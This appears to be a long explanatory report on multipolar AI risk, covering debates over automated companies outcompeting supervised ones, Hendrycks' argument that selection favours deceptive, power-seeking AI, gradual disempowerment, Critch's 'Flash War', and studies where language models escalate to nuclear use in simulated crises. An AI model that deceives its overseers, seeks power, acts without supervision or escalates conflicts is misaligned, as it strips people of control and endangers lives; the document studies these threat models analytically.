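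The fall is actually smaller. If everyone earns the same return and reinvests what they save, wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate *s*. Your share is then multiplied by

10,000^((*s* − 0.99) ÷ 0.99)

For *s* = 0.95 this is 10,000^(−0.04 ÷ 0.99), or about 0.69, so you lose less than a third of your share. The economy would have to grow about 28-million-fold for your share to halve.

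| Your savings rate | What remains of your share | Growth of your own wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 69% | 6,900-fold |
| 90% | 43% | 4,300-fold |
| 75% | 11% | 1,100-fold |
| 50% | 1% | 105-fold |
| 25% | 0.1% | 10-fold |

Christiano put the world's savings rate at the time at about 25 per cent. If people kept saving at that rate while automated companies saved 99 per cent, people would become ten times richer, but their share of the world's wealth would fall to a thousandth of what it had been. Ten times today's wealth would easily pay for food and housing at today's prices, but the owners of nearly everything else might outbid people for land or take their property. This scenario therefore gives some support to Critch's fear, even though people become richer in it.

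Taxes could reverse the trend, since they usually move much more money from savers to spenders than these differences in savings move the other way. Countries might cut taxes to attract companies, but Christiano expected that to happen slowly. He also thought war would move far more wealth than either taxes or savings.

The savings example also leaves out Critch's main concern, which is that boards fall behind because supervising their AI takes time and lowers the return on everything they invest. If a supervised company grows 4 per cent more slowly than the rest of the economy, it does about as well as the investor who saves 95 per cent. If it grows only half as fast, its share of the economy falls to 1 per cent of its starting level by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. Christiano's calculation shows that owners can afford to live well, but close supervision may still slow their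 growth too much for them to keep up.

### How a taste for power might spread

Critch accepted that keeping humans alive would be a very small burden in the long run. He thought the advantage of ignoring human values would matter early, while several powers were competing. To explain why, he imagined two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. Inside A, a subculture grows up that cares only about efficiency and power. Its AI does exactly what its members want. The subculture makes A more productive, in steps too small to prompt the leaders of A and B to meet and stop it. By the time B feels threatened, A's leaders are too weak to suppress the subculture, and B allows one of its own.

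Christiano asked why people who love power would win, since others could invest just as much in gaining influence and use it for better purposes later. Critch answered that the easiest way for those others to gain influence may be to copy the power-loving subculture or invest in it, which makes it stronger. He also drew on a suggestion by Wei Dai, another regular contributor to LessWrong, that groups with uniform values may cooperate better than mixed ones.

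Christiano didn't see how this applied to rival companies. If American and Chinese manufacturers both wanted to make as many widgets as possible, an American company that gave its methods to a Chinese competitor would lose out to one that sold them. Competition would therefore weed out the generous company. Critch thought that two automated monopolies could still agree to charge each other less if both gained by it. They could, but two companies that cared about their shareholders could make the same agreement. Christiano and Critch still disagreed when the exchange ended.

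Critch never fully explained what gives the subculture its initial advantage. The most plausible explanation is that its members don't stop to check on their AI, so the argument again depends on supervision. His story still shows a limit of Kosoy and Christiano's objection. If the owners who prosper don't care whether humanity survives, AI that serves them faithfully will not protect anyone else.

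Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave a more general version of this worry in 2023, when he argued that natural selection would favour AI systems over humans. Selection works wherever individuals differ, later ones inherit traits from earlier ones, and some traits lead to more copies. AI systems meet all three conditions, because developers build many variants, base new models on old ones, and make more copies of whatever succeeds. Hendrycks expected companies and armies under pressure to choose systems that act without supervision, and he feared that deception and the pursuit of power would also help a system to spread, even if nobody wanted those traits.

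A small advantage compounds here as it did for automated companies, but over generations instead of years. If developers copy agents with some trait 10 per cent more often than other agents, the trait spreads from half of all agents to 99 per cent in about 50 generations. That many generations of software might take a decade or two, or much less if AI designs its own successors, compared with more than a thousand years for people.

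But this argument doesn't establish which traits spread. Farmers have bred cattle for thousands of years, generally making them tamer. As long as people choose which AI systems to copy, a system spreads by pleasing its buyers, who can reject one they catch lying or grabbing power. If buyers couldn't detect the traits that Hendrycks feared, or if other machines did the buying, those traits would spread. Christiano's story shows how buyers could fail to detect them, and the Production Web shows how machines could come to do the buying.

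### How fast markets punish inefficiency

Critch and Hendrycks both assume that markets will replace slower companies with faster ones before anyone intervenes. Adam Shimi, who reviewed Critch's essay, said this assumption troubled him most, although he valued the essay enough to make everyone he mentored in alignment study it.

Economists have found that producers can survive in a market despite being much less efficient than their competitors. Chad Syverson found that within narrowly defined American industries, a factory at the 90th percentile of productivity made almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow found gaps of more than five to one in China and India. If competition quickly removed less efficient producers, such gaps should not last in industries that have existed for decades.

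Individual factories move up and down the productivity rankings. In a 2011 review, Syverson reported that a factory typically keeps between 60 and 80 per cent of its productivity lead or lag from one year to the next. At that rate, 8 to 33 per cent would remain after five years. Many laggards therefore catch up or leave the market, and new ones take their place. A 2008 paper by Syverson, Lucia Foster and John Haltiwanger found that a factory's survival depends on its profits, which reflect how much customers want its products as well as how cheaply it makes them. A company with higher costs might therefore survive if people trusted it because humans supervised its AI.

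By these standards, a company that loses 10 per cent of its productivity to board meetings has little to fear from competitors for years. But a factory that makes half as much as its best competitor usually stays behind by about the same amount, while in Critch's story the gap keeps widening. If unsupervised companies doubled their output every year and supervised ones grew by half, a supervised company that started level with its rivals would make less than a quarter as much as each of them after five years. Few markets have had such a large difference in growth for long, so there is little evidence about whether the slower companies would survive.

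AI has spread more slowly than it has improved. According to the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share of American companies using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 per cent in autumn 2023 to 9.7 per cent in August 2025. The ratio of users to non-users grew by about 70 per cent a year. At that pace, AI would reach 90 per cent of companies around 2033, although the much stronger models of 2026 may well have sped up adoption. The increase came largely from existing companies adopting AI. This is better for owners than being replaced by rivals, because a company that adopts AI by choice can also decide how closely to supervise it.

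*My AI Opinions* predicts that superhuman AI will probably arrive before AI of roughly human ability has finished spreading through the economy. If so, when AI becomes able to give very good warnings, many companies will still have human managers and governments will still have officials who can read them. That would help Shulman's case if the AI is honest. If it is not, the danger will come before markets have had time to push people out, and Kosoy and Christiano will have been right about where it would come from. Slow markets give less protection against Critch's fast scenario, in which software organisations take over in a little more than a year, before most existing companies can adapt.

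## How institutions could stop serving people

Critch and Christiano argued mainly about whether owners could keep control of their automated companies. Most people own little and have influence largely because others need their work, taxes and cooperation. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could remove this need throughout society. The title refers to a slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation. This could happen without any AI system seeking power or anyone intending it.

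Their argument makes six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems run on human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that harm people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
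5. Damage to one system spreads to the others.
6. If all of them drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and may be unable even to feed themselves.

The influence people have without trying is hard to judge, because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could function without them. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that the whole argument depends on how well institutions serve people today, which Kulveit and colleagues may have misjudged. One commenter pointed out that the citizens of a democracy couldn't reliably get a particular company to switch off a data centre, even if most of them wanted to. Kulveit and colleagues only need institutions to serve people to some degree today, since people can lose whatever influence they have. But the less influence people have now, the less of any future loss is due to AI.

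### Wages and spending

Kulveit and colleagues put workers' pay at about 60 per cent of US GDP and consumer spending at about 70 per cent. People therefore do much of the economy's work and, through their spending, decide most of what it produces. Farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply coffee because customers pay for it, and most customers can pay because they have jobs. If AI did the work, people would lose their wages and have less to spend. Strikes would lose their power, and a company that people refused to work for could use AI instead.

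Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to others. According to the paper, AI will probably compete in nearly all mental work, which would leave fewer kinds of work to move to. Workers might get little warning from their wages, which in a simplified model in the paper rise while AI automates the first tasks and collapse before it has automated the last. People may also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take. Employers would then find fewer skilled workers and automate sooner.

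In relative disempowerment, people stay well off or even grow richer but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment can become absolute through goods in fixed supply, such as land. Suppose the economy grows 100-fold while people's share of income falls from 100 to 1 per cent. Their income is unchanged, and it buys more of anything that has become cheaper. But if everyone, including automated companies, spends the same fraction of income on land, people can afford only 1 per cent of the land.

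Low influence may also be temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes how much influence people have at a given time from the chance that they have lost it for good. People often delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules. On this view, disempowerment is permanent only when there is no realistic way to restore human influence.

### Taxes, police and laws

Governments have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think this need did much to produce public schooling and wider political rights, because states wanted skilled workers and motivated armies. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse orders. With automated surveillance and weapons, a government could stop protests before they began, without asking any officer to fire on a crowd. If AI also drafted and interpreted the laws, citizens might need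 AI to understand them.

Taxes are the easiest of these links to put into numbers. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, quote a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing wages:

highest possible revenue ÷ GDP = *w* ÷ (1 + *εw*)

Here *w* is labour's share of national income and *ε* measures how much less people work when taxes rise. The table uses an invented *ε* of 0.5.

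| Labour's share of income | Most that wage taxes can raise, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 60% | 46% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 10% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1% |

Real governments collect much less tax than they could, so they could offset some loss of the tax base by raising rates. But once workers earned only a tenth of national income, no tax rate on their earnings would raise enough to pay for a modern state. The government would have to rely on taxes from AI companies, and would have less financial reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and content.

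### Ideas that no longer need people

Ideas and customs compete for people's attention, and some spread even though they do harm. Until now they have needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear along with them, which limited the harm. Kulveit and colleagues fear that this limit will vanish if AI systems can create ideas and pass them to one another.

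Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce the same behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm and spread because people found it fascinating, so the case supports only part of the claim, but it does show that a pattern can pass from one company's AI to another's without anyone planning it.

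### How one loss speeds another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections through which the state might restrain companies, and culture might restrain the state, can also spread harm. Tobacco companies, for instance, spent decades using their money to influence both laws and public attitudes.

Fixing a problem can also move it elsewhere. If the state replaces lost wages with regular payments, people depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. If the state protects people from manipulative AI by regulating what AI may say, it gains power over what they hear.

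A small model shows how much these connections matter. Suppose that AI on its own would cost people 10 per cent of their influence in each of the three systems, and that every point lost in one causes *k* further points of loss in each of the other two. The final loss *x* in each system satisfies *x* = 10 + 2*kx*, so

*x* = 10 ÷ (1 − 2*k*)

| *k* | Final loss of influence in each system |
|---|---|
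| −0.25 (the systems repair one another) | 7% |
| 0 (no connection) | 10% |
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 50% |
| 0.5 or more | Everything |

The result depends heavily on *k*, which nobody has measured. The paper gives reasons to expect *k* to be positive. But states sometimes break up monopolies and newspapers sometimes expose corrupt officials, so *k* could be positive in some countries and negative in others.

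### States that live on oil

Some governments already get most of their income from sources other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and use "resource curse" for the claim that oil and mineral wealth makes government worse. Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as a precedent for institutions that stop serving people. People who pay no tax have less reason to take part in politics, and rulers can use oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal.

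Michael Ross reviewed hundreds of studies published since 2001 on the political resource curse. He found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer, increases certain kinds of corruption, and helps trigger violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries.

Other researchers doubt that oil is the cause. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo asked whether today's oil-rich autocracies would have been any more democratic without oil, and concluded that dependence on natural resources does not undermine democratisation. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010), a survey of such work, also describes a study in which Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte found that countries rich in resources tend to have better institutions and faster growth. They argued that conflict and bad institutions make a country dependent on resources.

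These findings are easier to reconcile if oil helps autocrats stay in power but seldom turns a democracy into an autocracy. Norway fits this pattern, since it was a democracy long before it found oil. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) cites Norway's petroleum fund and state investment funds in Singapore and Abu Dhabi as evidence that a capable state can turn concentrated income into public wealth. Abu Dhabi is a monarchy, though, so public wealth doesn't guarantee that the public has a say. Several Gulf states provide generously for citizens who cannot vote their rulers out, which is close to relative disempowerment.

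The comparison between oil states and AI fails in at least three ways. First, Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals, offices and army, and it taxes their wages. AI could end that dependence too, so the history of oil states may understate the danger. Second, oil stays where it is, whereas *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) notes that companies present AI as something any country can "grow". A government can seize an oil field more easily than it can tax profits that a company books abroad. Third, oil states sell largely to foreigners, while many AI companies sell to ordinary people and would lose revenue if their customers had no income. This would no longer protect people if automated companies traded mainly with one another, as they do in the Production Web.

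### Davidson's critique

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, thinks that the convincing versions of this story rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that wages will disappear but points out that people will still own capital. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the people who own capital, and superhuman AI can invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, competition may push their wages down to the cost of running the systems, because companies can always build more computers. If AI systems still earned more than that, governments could tax the income at over 50 per cent and give the money to people.

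Whether this protects most people depends on the tax. According to the Taiwanese site Yam News (2026), US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in November that the richest 1 per cent of American households own about a third of all wealth, the richest tenth nearly three quarters, and the poorer half 2 per cent. Suppose that nobody earns wages, all wealth yields the same return, and the government divides the proceeds of a 50 per cent tax equally among all households.

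| Households | Share of income without the tax | Share of income with the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 33% | 17% |
| Richest 10% | 75% | 43% |
| Poorer half | 2% | 26% |

Without the tax, humans keep all the income, but half of households get almost none of it. Davidson agrees that economic power would become very concentrated, but he distinguishes this from humanity as a whole losing power.

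He argues that people with money will still shape culture by deciding which ideas and entertainment sell. He also argues that when AI exploits people, others will see them doing badly and will copy people who are doing well.

Davidson's objection is strongest for the state. Like Shulman, he thinks that if alignment is solved, honest AI can warn the people who would have to agree, in this case the few dozen who run the leading governments and AI companies. These people also deal with one another repeatedly, he adds, so they can reward restraint and punish cheating. He finds it hard to see how they would all end up powerless. He guesses that this outcome, with alignment solved, is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Forethought puts the chance of control by fewer than 25 people at 23 per cent, and a tenth of that would be about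 2 per cent.

He also objects that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, because humans are often selfish and incompetent. He argues that a gradual problem gives people time to study it and respond, so much of the work can wait. He adds that slightly misaligned AI may not stay that way for long, because millions of AI researchers working at more than a hundred times human speed would either fix the fault or turn out to be too misaligned to try.

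Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagined about 20 AI companies in several rival blocs. Their customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the long-term danger, and people come to believe that AI deserves a growing share of resources. Governments can't make a deal because neither side's AI can verify the other's without inspecting its training, and neither side will allow that until it trusts the inspector. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still thought it unlikely.

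### Kulveit's reply

Jan Kulveit answered that the dispute depends on what "aligned" means. Davidson would worry much less about gradual disempowerment if AI did what its developer wanted and handled conflicts between the developer's wishes reasonably well. Kulveit thinks it could happen even then. An AI that serves a ministry may put the institution's interests above those of the minister, who ends up signing whatever the AI produces. If the AI serves the head of government personally, the country has moved towards a dictatorship. Davidson asked why the people in office wouldn't notice and change the AI's goals.

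Kulveit also doubted that owning capital would be enough. During an upheaval it is hard to own a little of everything that will become valuable, and both property and taxes depend on the state to enforce them. Davidson had suggested that the state could give everyone capital, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns, so that it needn't redistribute income every year. But the state would still have to respect those accounts. Someone replying on Kulveit's behalf noted that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. Irwin and colleagues point out that AI companies are also hard to tax, because multinationals can move profits to low-tax countries. They propose charging the tax where customers use the AI.

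Both sides used history. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, noted that English aristocrats owned the land and had political connections, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Kulveit pointed to British kings, since officials still collect taxes in the monarch's name but the monarch no longer controls the money. A commenter objected that kings did not lose power quietly, since Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and drove out James II. That looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one. The aristocrats are the better example, although they lost importance without becoming poor, and they lacked the superhuman investment advice that AI could give people.

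The person replying for Kulveit added that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, but only after earlier investors had made large gains. Such barriers favour well-connected people, which fits Davidson's prediction better than Kulveit's.

On culture, Kulveit argued that what people want is not fixed. For example, anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence right-wing Americans on Twitter, including the far richer Elon Musk. Davidson answered that humans would own the AI systems that produce culture. But an owner who earns money from clickbait has little reason to stop producing it.

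Kulveit says such discussions often become a shell game. When he says that people will lose economic power, his listeners reply that the state will redistribute income. When he says that the state will need people less, they reply that democratic culture will hold it in check, and when he raises culture, they return to markets or government. Each answer is reasonable alone, but all three systems are losing the same support at the same time. He also complains that people avoid the argument by turning to more familiar AI risks. That may be true of some critics, but it doesn't address the objection from Davidson, who discussed all three systems and asked why, if they serve people fairly well now, they wouldn't help keep one another that way.

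Kulveit also hasn't shown how the last few dozen powerful people would lose control. A co-author suggested that they might knowingly agree to let their AI take over after a century in return for wealth and power until then. Rivals would then have to accept similar bargains to keep up. This is possible, but it requires nearly all of these people to care little about what happens after that century.

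Davidson and Kulveit disagree much less about what happens to everyone else. Davidson accepts that markets, politics and culture could strip most people of influence without anyone trying to seize power, and he considers this a separate route to extreme concentration of power. They differ more on whether the problem can wait. Davidson advises responding when it appears, which assumes that people will still have the votes, money and reliable information to respond with. Kulveit expects them to lose all three. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a separate critique by sociologists, objects that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress.

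### Human influence in the 2026 figures

American workers' share of income fell to a record low of 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (*Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*). The share had stayed between about 60 and 65 per cent from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). A broader measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, fell to 49.6 per cent in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half.

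These figures are in tension with the paper's statement that labour's share has been remarkably stable for over a century, though the paper used a different data set. They are also weak evidence about AI. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, puts the official measure at 66.2 per cent in late 1960. It has since fallen by an average of about 0.2 percentage points a year, and at that pace it would take some 260 years to reach zero. Most of the fall came before AI could do much office work. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, quotes an economist who thinks that even the recent productivity gains predate AI. A fall of several percentage points within two or three years, with rapid growth in output, would be much stronger evidence.

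Call centres give a clearer signal, because chatbots do the same work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* finds that worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, but in none of the previous 62 quarterly readings, which go back to 2009. In middle-income countries, call-centre jobs grew in step with other office work until ChatGPT appeared. They then stalled or declined while other office work kept growing, so a general slump can't explain the difference. Only 10.8 per cent of the workers there who change jobs move into better-paid technical or customer-success roles.

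The Philippines is an exception. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the country's outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and is still growing. *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) gives an industry association's count of 1.68 million for contact centres and related services. Companies may be moving the remaining work from rich countries to cheaper ones, which would allow Philippine employment to grow while the world total shrinks.

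American employers announced 617,189 job cuts in the first ten months of 2026 and blamed AI for 121,401 of them, according to Yam News. In the whole of 2025, they blamed AI for 54,836. But in October 2026 they blamed it for only 1,265, the lowest monthly figure of the year. Employers also have reasons to blame AI rather than weak sales. Barr said in November that AI had so far displaced relatively few workers.

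How much people delegate decisions to AI is the hardest part to measure. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the fraction of major company decisions made mainly by AI, the amount of money AI spends without supervision, and AI's own share of GDP. The available surveys mostly count users instead. Yam News puts the share of American businesses using AI at 17 to 20 per cent between December 2025 and May 2026, which includes companies that use it to draft emails as well as those that let it choose their suppliers.

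People could also lose influence while still appearing to make the decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams are more efficient, they will win business even if their work reflects human values less well. Employment figures would not show this loss of influence, because the people in those teams would still have jobs. Counting how often they overrule the AI would help, but they might rarely do so either because its advice is good or because they have stopped checking it.

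## How automated systems can escalate a conflict

Approving whatever an AI system recommends would be most dangerous in a missile-warning centre. Critch's story "Flash War", in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, is about such a centre. Two countries each develop AI to monitor the other's weapons, such as nuclear missiles or fleets of armed robots. Each hopes to deter an attack by showing that it would detect one and retaliate.

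In the first version, each country sets its system to annihilate the enemy and its allies automatically if it detects an attack. One day country A's system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In the second version, teams of people monitor the systems and are publicly instructed to order the same retaliation if they perceive an attack. Country A's system malfunctions and gives one of the teams false information, and the resulting war kills everyone.

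Critch describes the process the two versions share as "the deterrence of major threats with major threats". A faulty sensor starts the war only because two countries distrust each other, keep their weapons ready and have no way to calm a crisis. This process plausibly has a control loop, because a country that slows its response becomes a more tempting target for a surprise attack. So even after a scare, its generals have reason to keep the missiles on alert.

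Critch also imagines a slow war, in which each side reluctantly builds deadlier and deadlier robots until nobody is left. He thinks a flash war might be more likely to end in extinction, because a slow one gives peacemakers more chances to step in.

### Accidents that spread too fast to stop

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however competent their operators are. These systems are complex, so small faults can combine in ways that nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, which means their parts are linked so directly that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. A nuclear power station has both properties, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since a class can wait a week if the lecturer falls ill.

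Perrow's best-known example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Another instrument suggested there was too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

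Safety devices can make matters worse because they add parts that can fail or mislead. Critch suggests that building a tightly coupled system is itself an agent-agnostic process, since people often try to fix the problems caused by one tight link by adding another. For example, a country with little time to judge a missile warning might automate the analysis. Its rival, now facing a faster opponent, would have reason to automate too.

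Two opposing warning systems are harder to make safe than a power station. Each reacts to the other, but engineers cannot test them together because each country keeps its own system secret.

### What a human veto is worth

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much the people in Critch's second version could help. Suppose that each of two countries has *r* false alarms a year and that a human stops any one of them from starting a war with probability *v*. Alarms then get past the humans at a combined rate of 2*r*(1 − *v*) a year. If the alarms are independent, the chance of war within *T* years is

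1 − exp(−2*r*(1 − *v*)*T*)

The table is based on one false alarm per country per decade (*r* = 0.1) and a 50-year period. The last column is for five countries, each with its own warning system, so the formula uses 5 instead of 2.

| Chance *v* that the veto works | Average wait for war, two countries | Chance of war in 50 years, two countries | Chance of war in 50 years, five countries |
|---|---|---|---|
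| 0 (no human) | 5 years | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 50 years | 63% | 92% |
| 0.99 | 500 years | 10% | 22% |
| 0.999 | 5,000 years | 1% | 2% |

Two countries that rely on officers to catch false alarms will more likely than not go to war within 50 years, even if the officers catch nine out of ten. Better sensors also reduce the risk, and halving the number of false alarms helps exactly as much as halving the number that officers fail to catch.

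Speed matters because it leaves less time to check alarms. Suppose an officer needs five minutes for each check, and each check exposes 90 per cent of false alarms. Ten minutes allow two checks, which together catch 99 per cent, while five minutes allow only one. Halving the time available would therefore raise the 50-year risk from 10 to 63 per cent. In practice, the second check would probably add less, especially if it relied on the same faulty satellite as the first.

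### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off high clouds.

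Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, so nobody knows how close the alarm came to causing a war. But he later told the BBC that he was the only officer in his team with a civilian education, and that any of the others would have reported an attack if they had been on duty.

If he was right, it mattered a great deal who was on duty that night. A defender of Critch could reply that over 50 years the risk depends on the average officer, and one officer like Petrov hardly changes that average. Petrov's decision also did not change the underlying process, since both countries kept their missiles ready to launch.

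However, the average officer depends on whom a country recruits and how it trains them. In the table, replacing an automatic system with officers who catch 99 per cent of false alarms increases the average time until war from 5 years to 500. Both versions of Critch's story end the same way, but a delay of centuries would give the two countries far more time to disarm. The threat of retaliation makes war possible whoever is on duty, but how likely war is depends heavily on who or what judges the warnings.

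Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to leave any decision about a nuclear strike to people (Jensen, Reynolds et al., *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, 2026). These promises rule out only the first version of Flash War. In the second, humans make the decision, but they have been told to trust a machine that turns out to be wrong.

### The flash crash of 2010

Automated systems in financial markets have already reacted to one another in an escalating spiral. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. US market regulators published their findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

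According to the report, an investment firm used a computer program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion in total. E-Minis are contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The program targeted sales equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts, then rapidly traded them among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Their trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived. The price fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes.

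An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading in E-Minis for five seconds to give buyers time to return. Duffy (2010), who chaired the company that runs the exchange, told the US Senate that trading resumed at 1,056.75 and that the price rose to 1,097 within three minutes.

The pause did not cover individual shares, some of which kept trading at a cent or at $100,000. The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), urged regulators to require similar pauses in all markets. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the Securities and Exchange Commission had already approved a rule in June that paused trading in a share nationwide for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes.

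Chilton (2010), a member of the futures regulator, concluded in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". A London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to manipulating the E-Mini market, including on the day of the crash, but how much he contributed to it is disputed. The regulators' report provides better evidence on whether the actor mattered. Within the previous year, the same investment firm had made a similarly large sale using a mixture of human traders and programs that took price and time into account. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell then, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May. The market was calmer during the earlier sale, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the method of selling mattered more than who was selling.

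An exchange can pause trading because every trade passes through it, and the exchanges also cancelled many of the most absurd trades afterwards. Two armies have no common operator who can pause them, and nobody can undo a missile strike.

### Language models in simulated crises

Armed forces and foreign ministries are starting to use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to analyse situations and draw up options. Even if a human makes the final decision, a model could influence it by making a nuclear threat look like a normal response.

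Jensen and colleagues tested this with 76 crisis scenarios written by experts in international relations. In each, a model advised one of the nine nuclear-armed states and chose between no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, and the threat or use of nuclear force. The eight models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. The study also used 75 scenarios on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, and collected about 380,000 answers in total.

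When answering questions about crises, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons from 8 per cent (ERNIE 4.5) to 23 per cent (GLM-4.7) of the time. Nearly all of these choices were threats. Gemini chose to use nuclear weapons most often, at 1.9 per cent, and Claude never did. On average, the models chose threats or use 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies.

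The models' answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions, and for 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked such a model the same question twice could get quite different advice. Consistency did not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model in crises.

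The study had no human answers for comparison, so these rates do not show whether the models are more warlike than people. In an earlier experiment, Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a hypothetical crisis between the United States and China without nuclear options.

Testing whether two systems provoke each other requires them to interact, which a series of single questions does not allow. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both models forecast the other's move, announced an intended action and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's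 choice with a more aggressive one and notified only that model.

| Share of games in which the model reached each level | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Deterrence worked poorly, with the opponent backing down only 25 per cent of the time after a nuclear threat or strike. No model made even a minimal concession, although eight of the available actions were concessions.

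GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war, but in two games a simulated accident turned its choice into one. In the first it had chosen a final nuclear warning, and in the second a series of battlefield nuclear strikes that it called "strictly limited". This is close to Critch's story, in which a malfunction is deadly because both sides have already prepared for annihilation.

In Payne's games, escalation also depended on which models played and on the situation they faced. In a scenario about defending an ally, a 16-turn game between Claude and Gemini escalated to the threat of strategic nuclear strikes. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear posturing. But GPT-5.2 was restrained only in games without a deadline. In games with a deadline, it always used tactical nuclear weapons, and its median peak on the escalation scale, where 1,000 is all-out war,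 was 900 instead of 175. It is hard to say whether the model or the situation mattered more, because there were only 21 games and those with deadlines also used different scenarios.

The language of the instructions can affect how often a model recommends a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), nine models read the same history of nine rounds between two invented countries and then chose a move for the country with nuclear weapons. Some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

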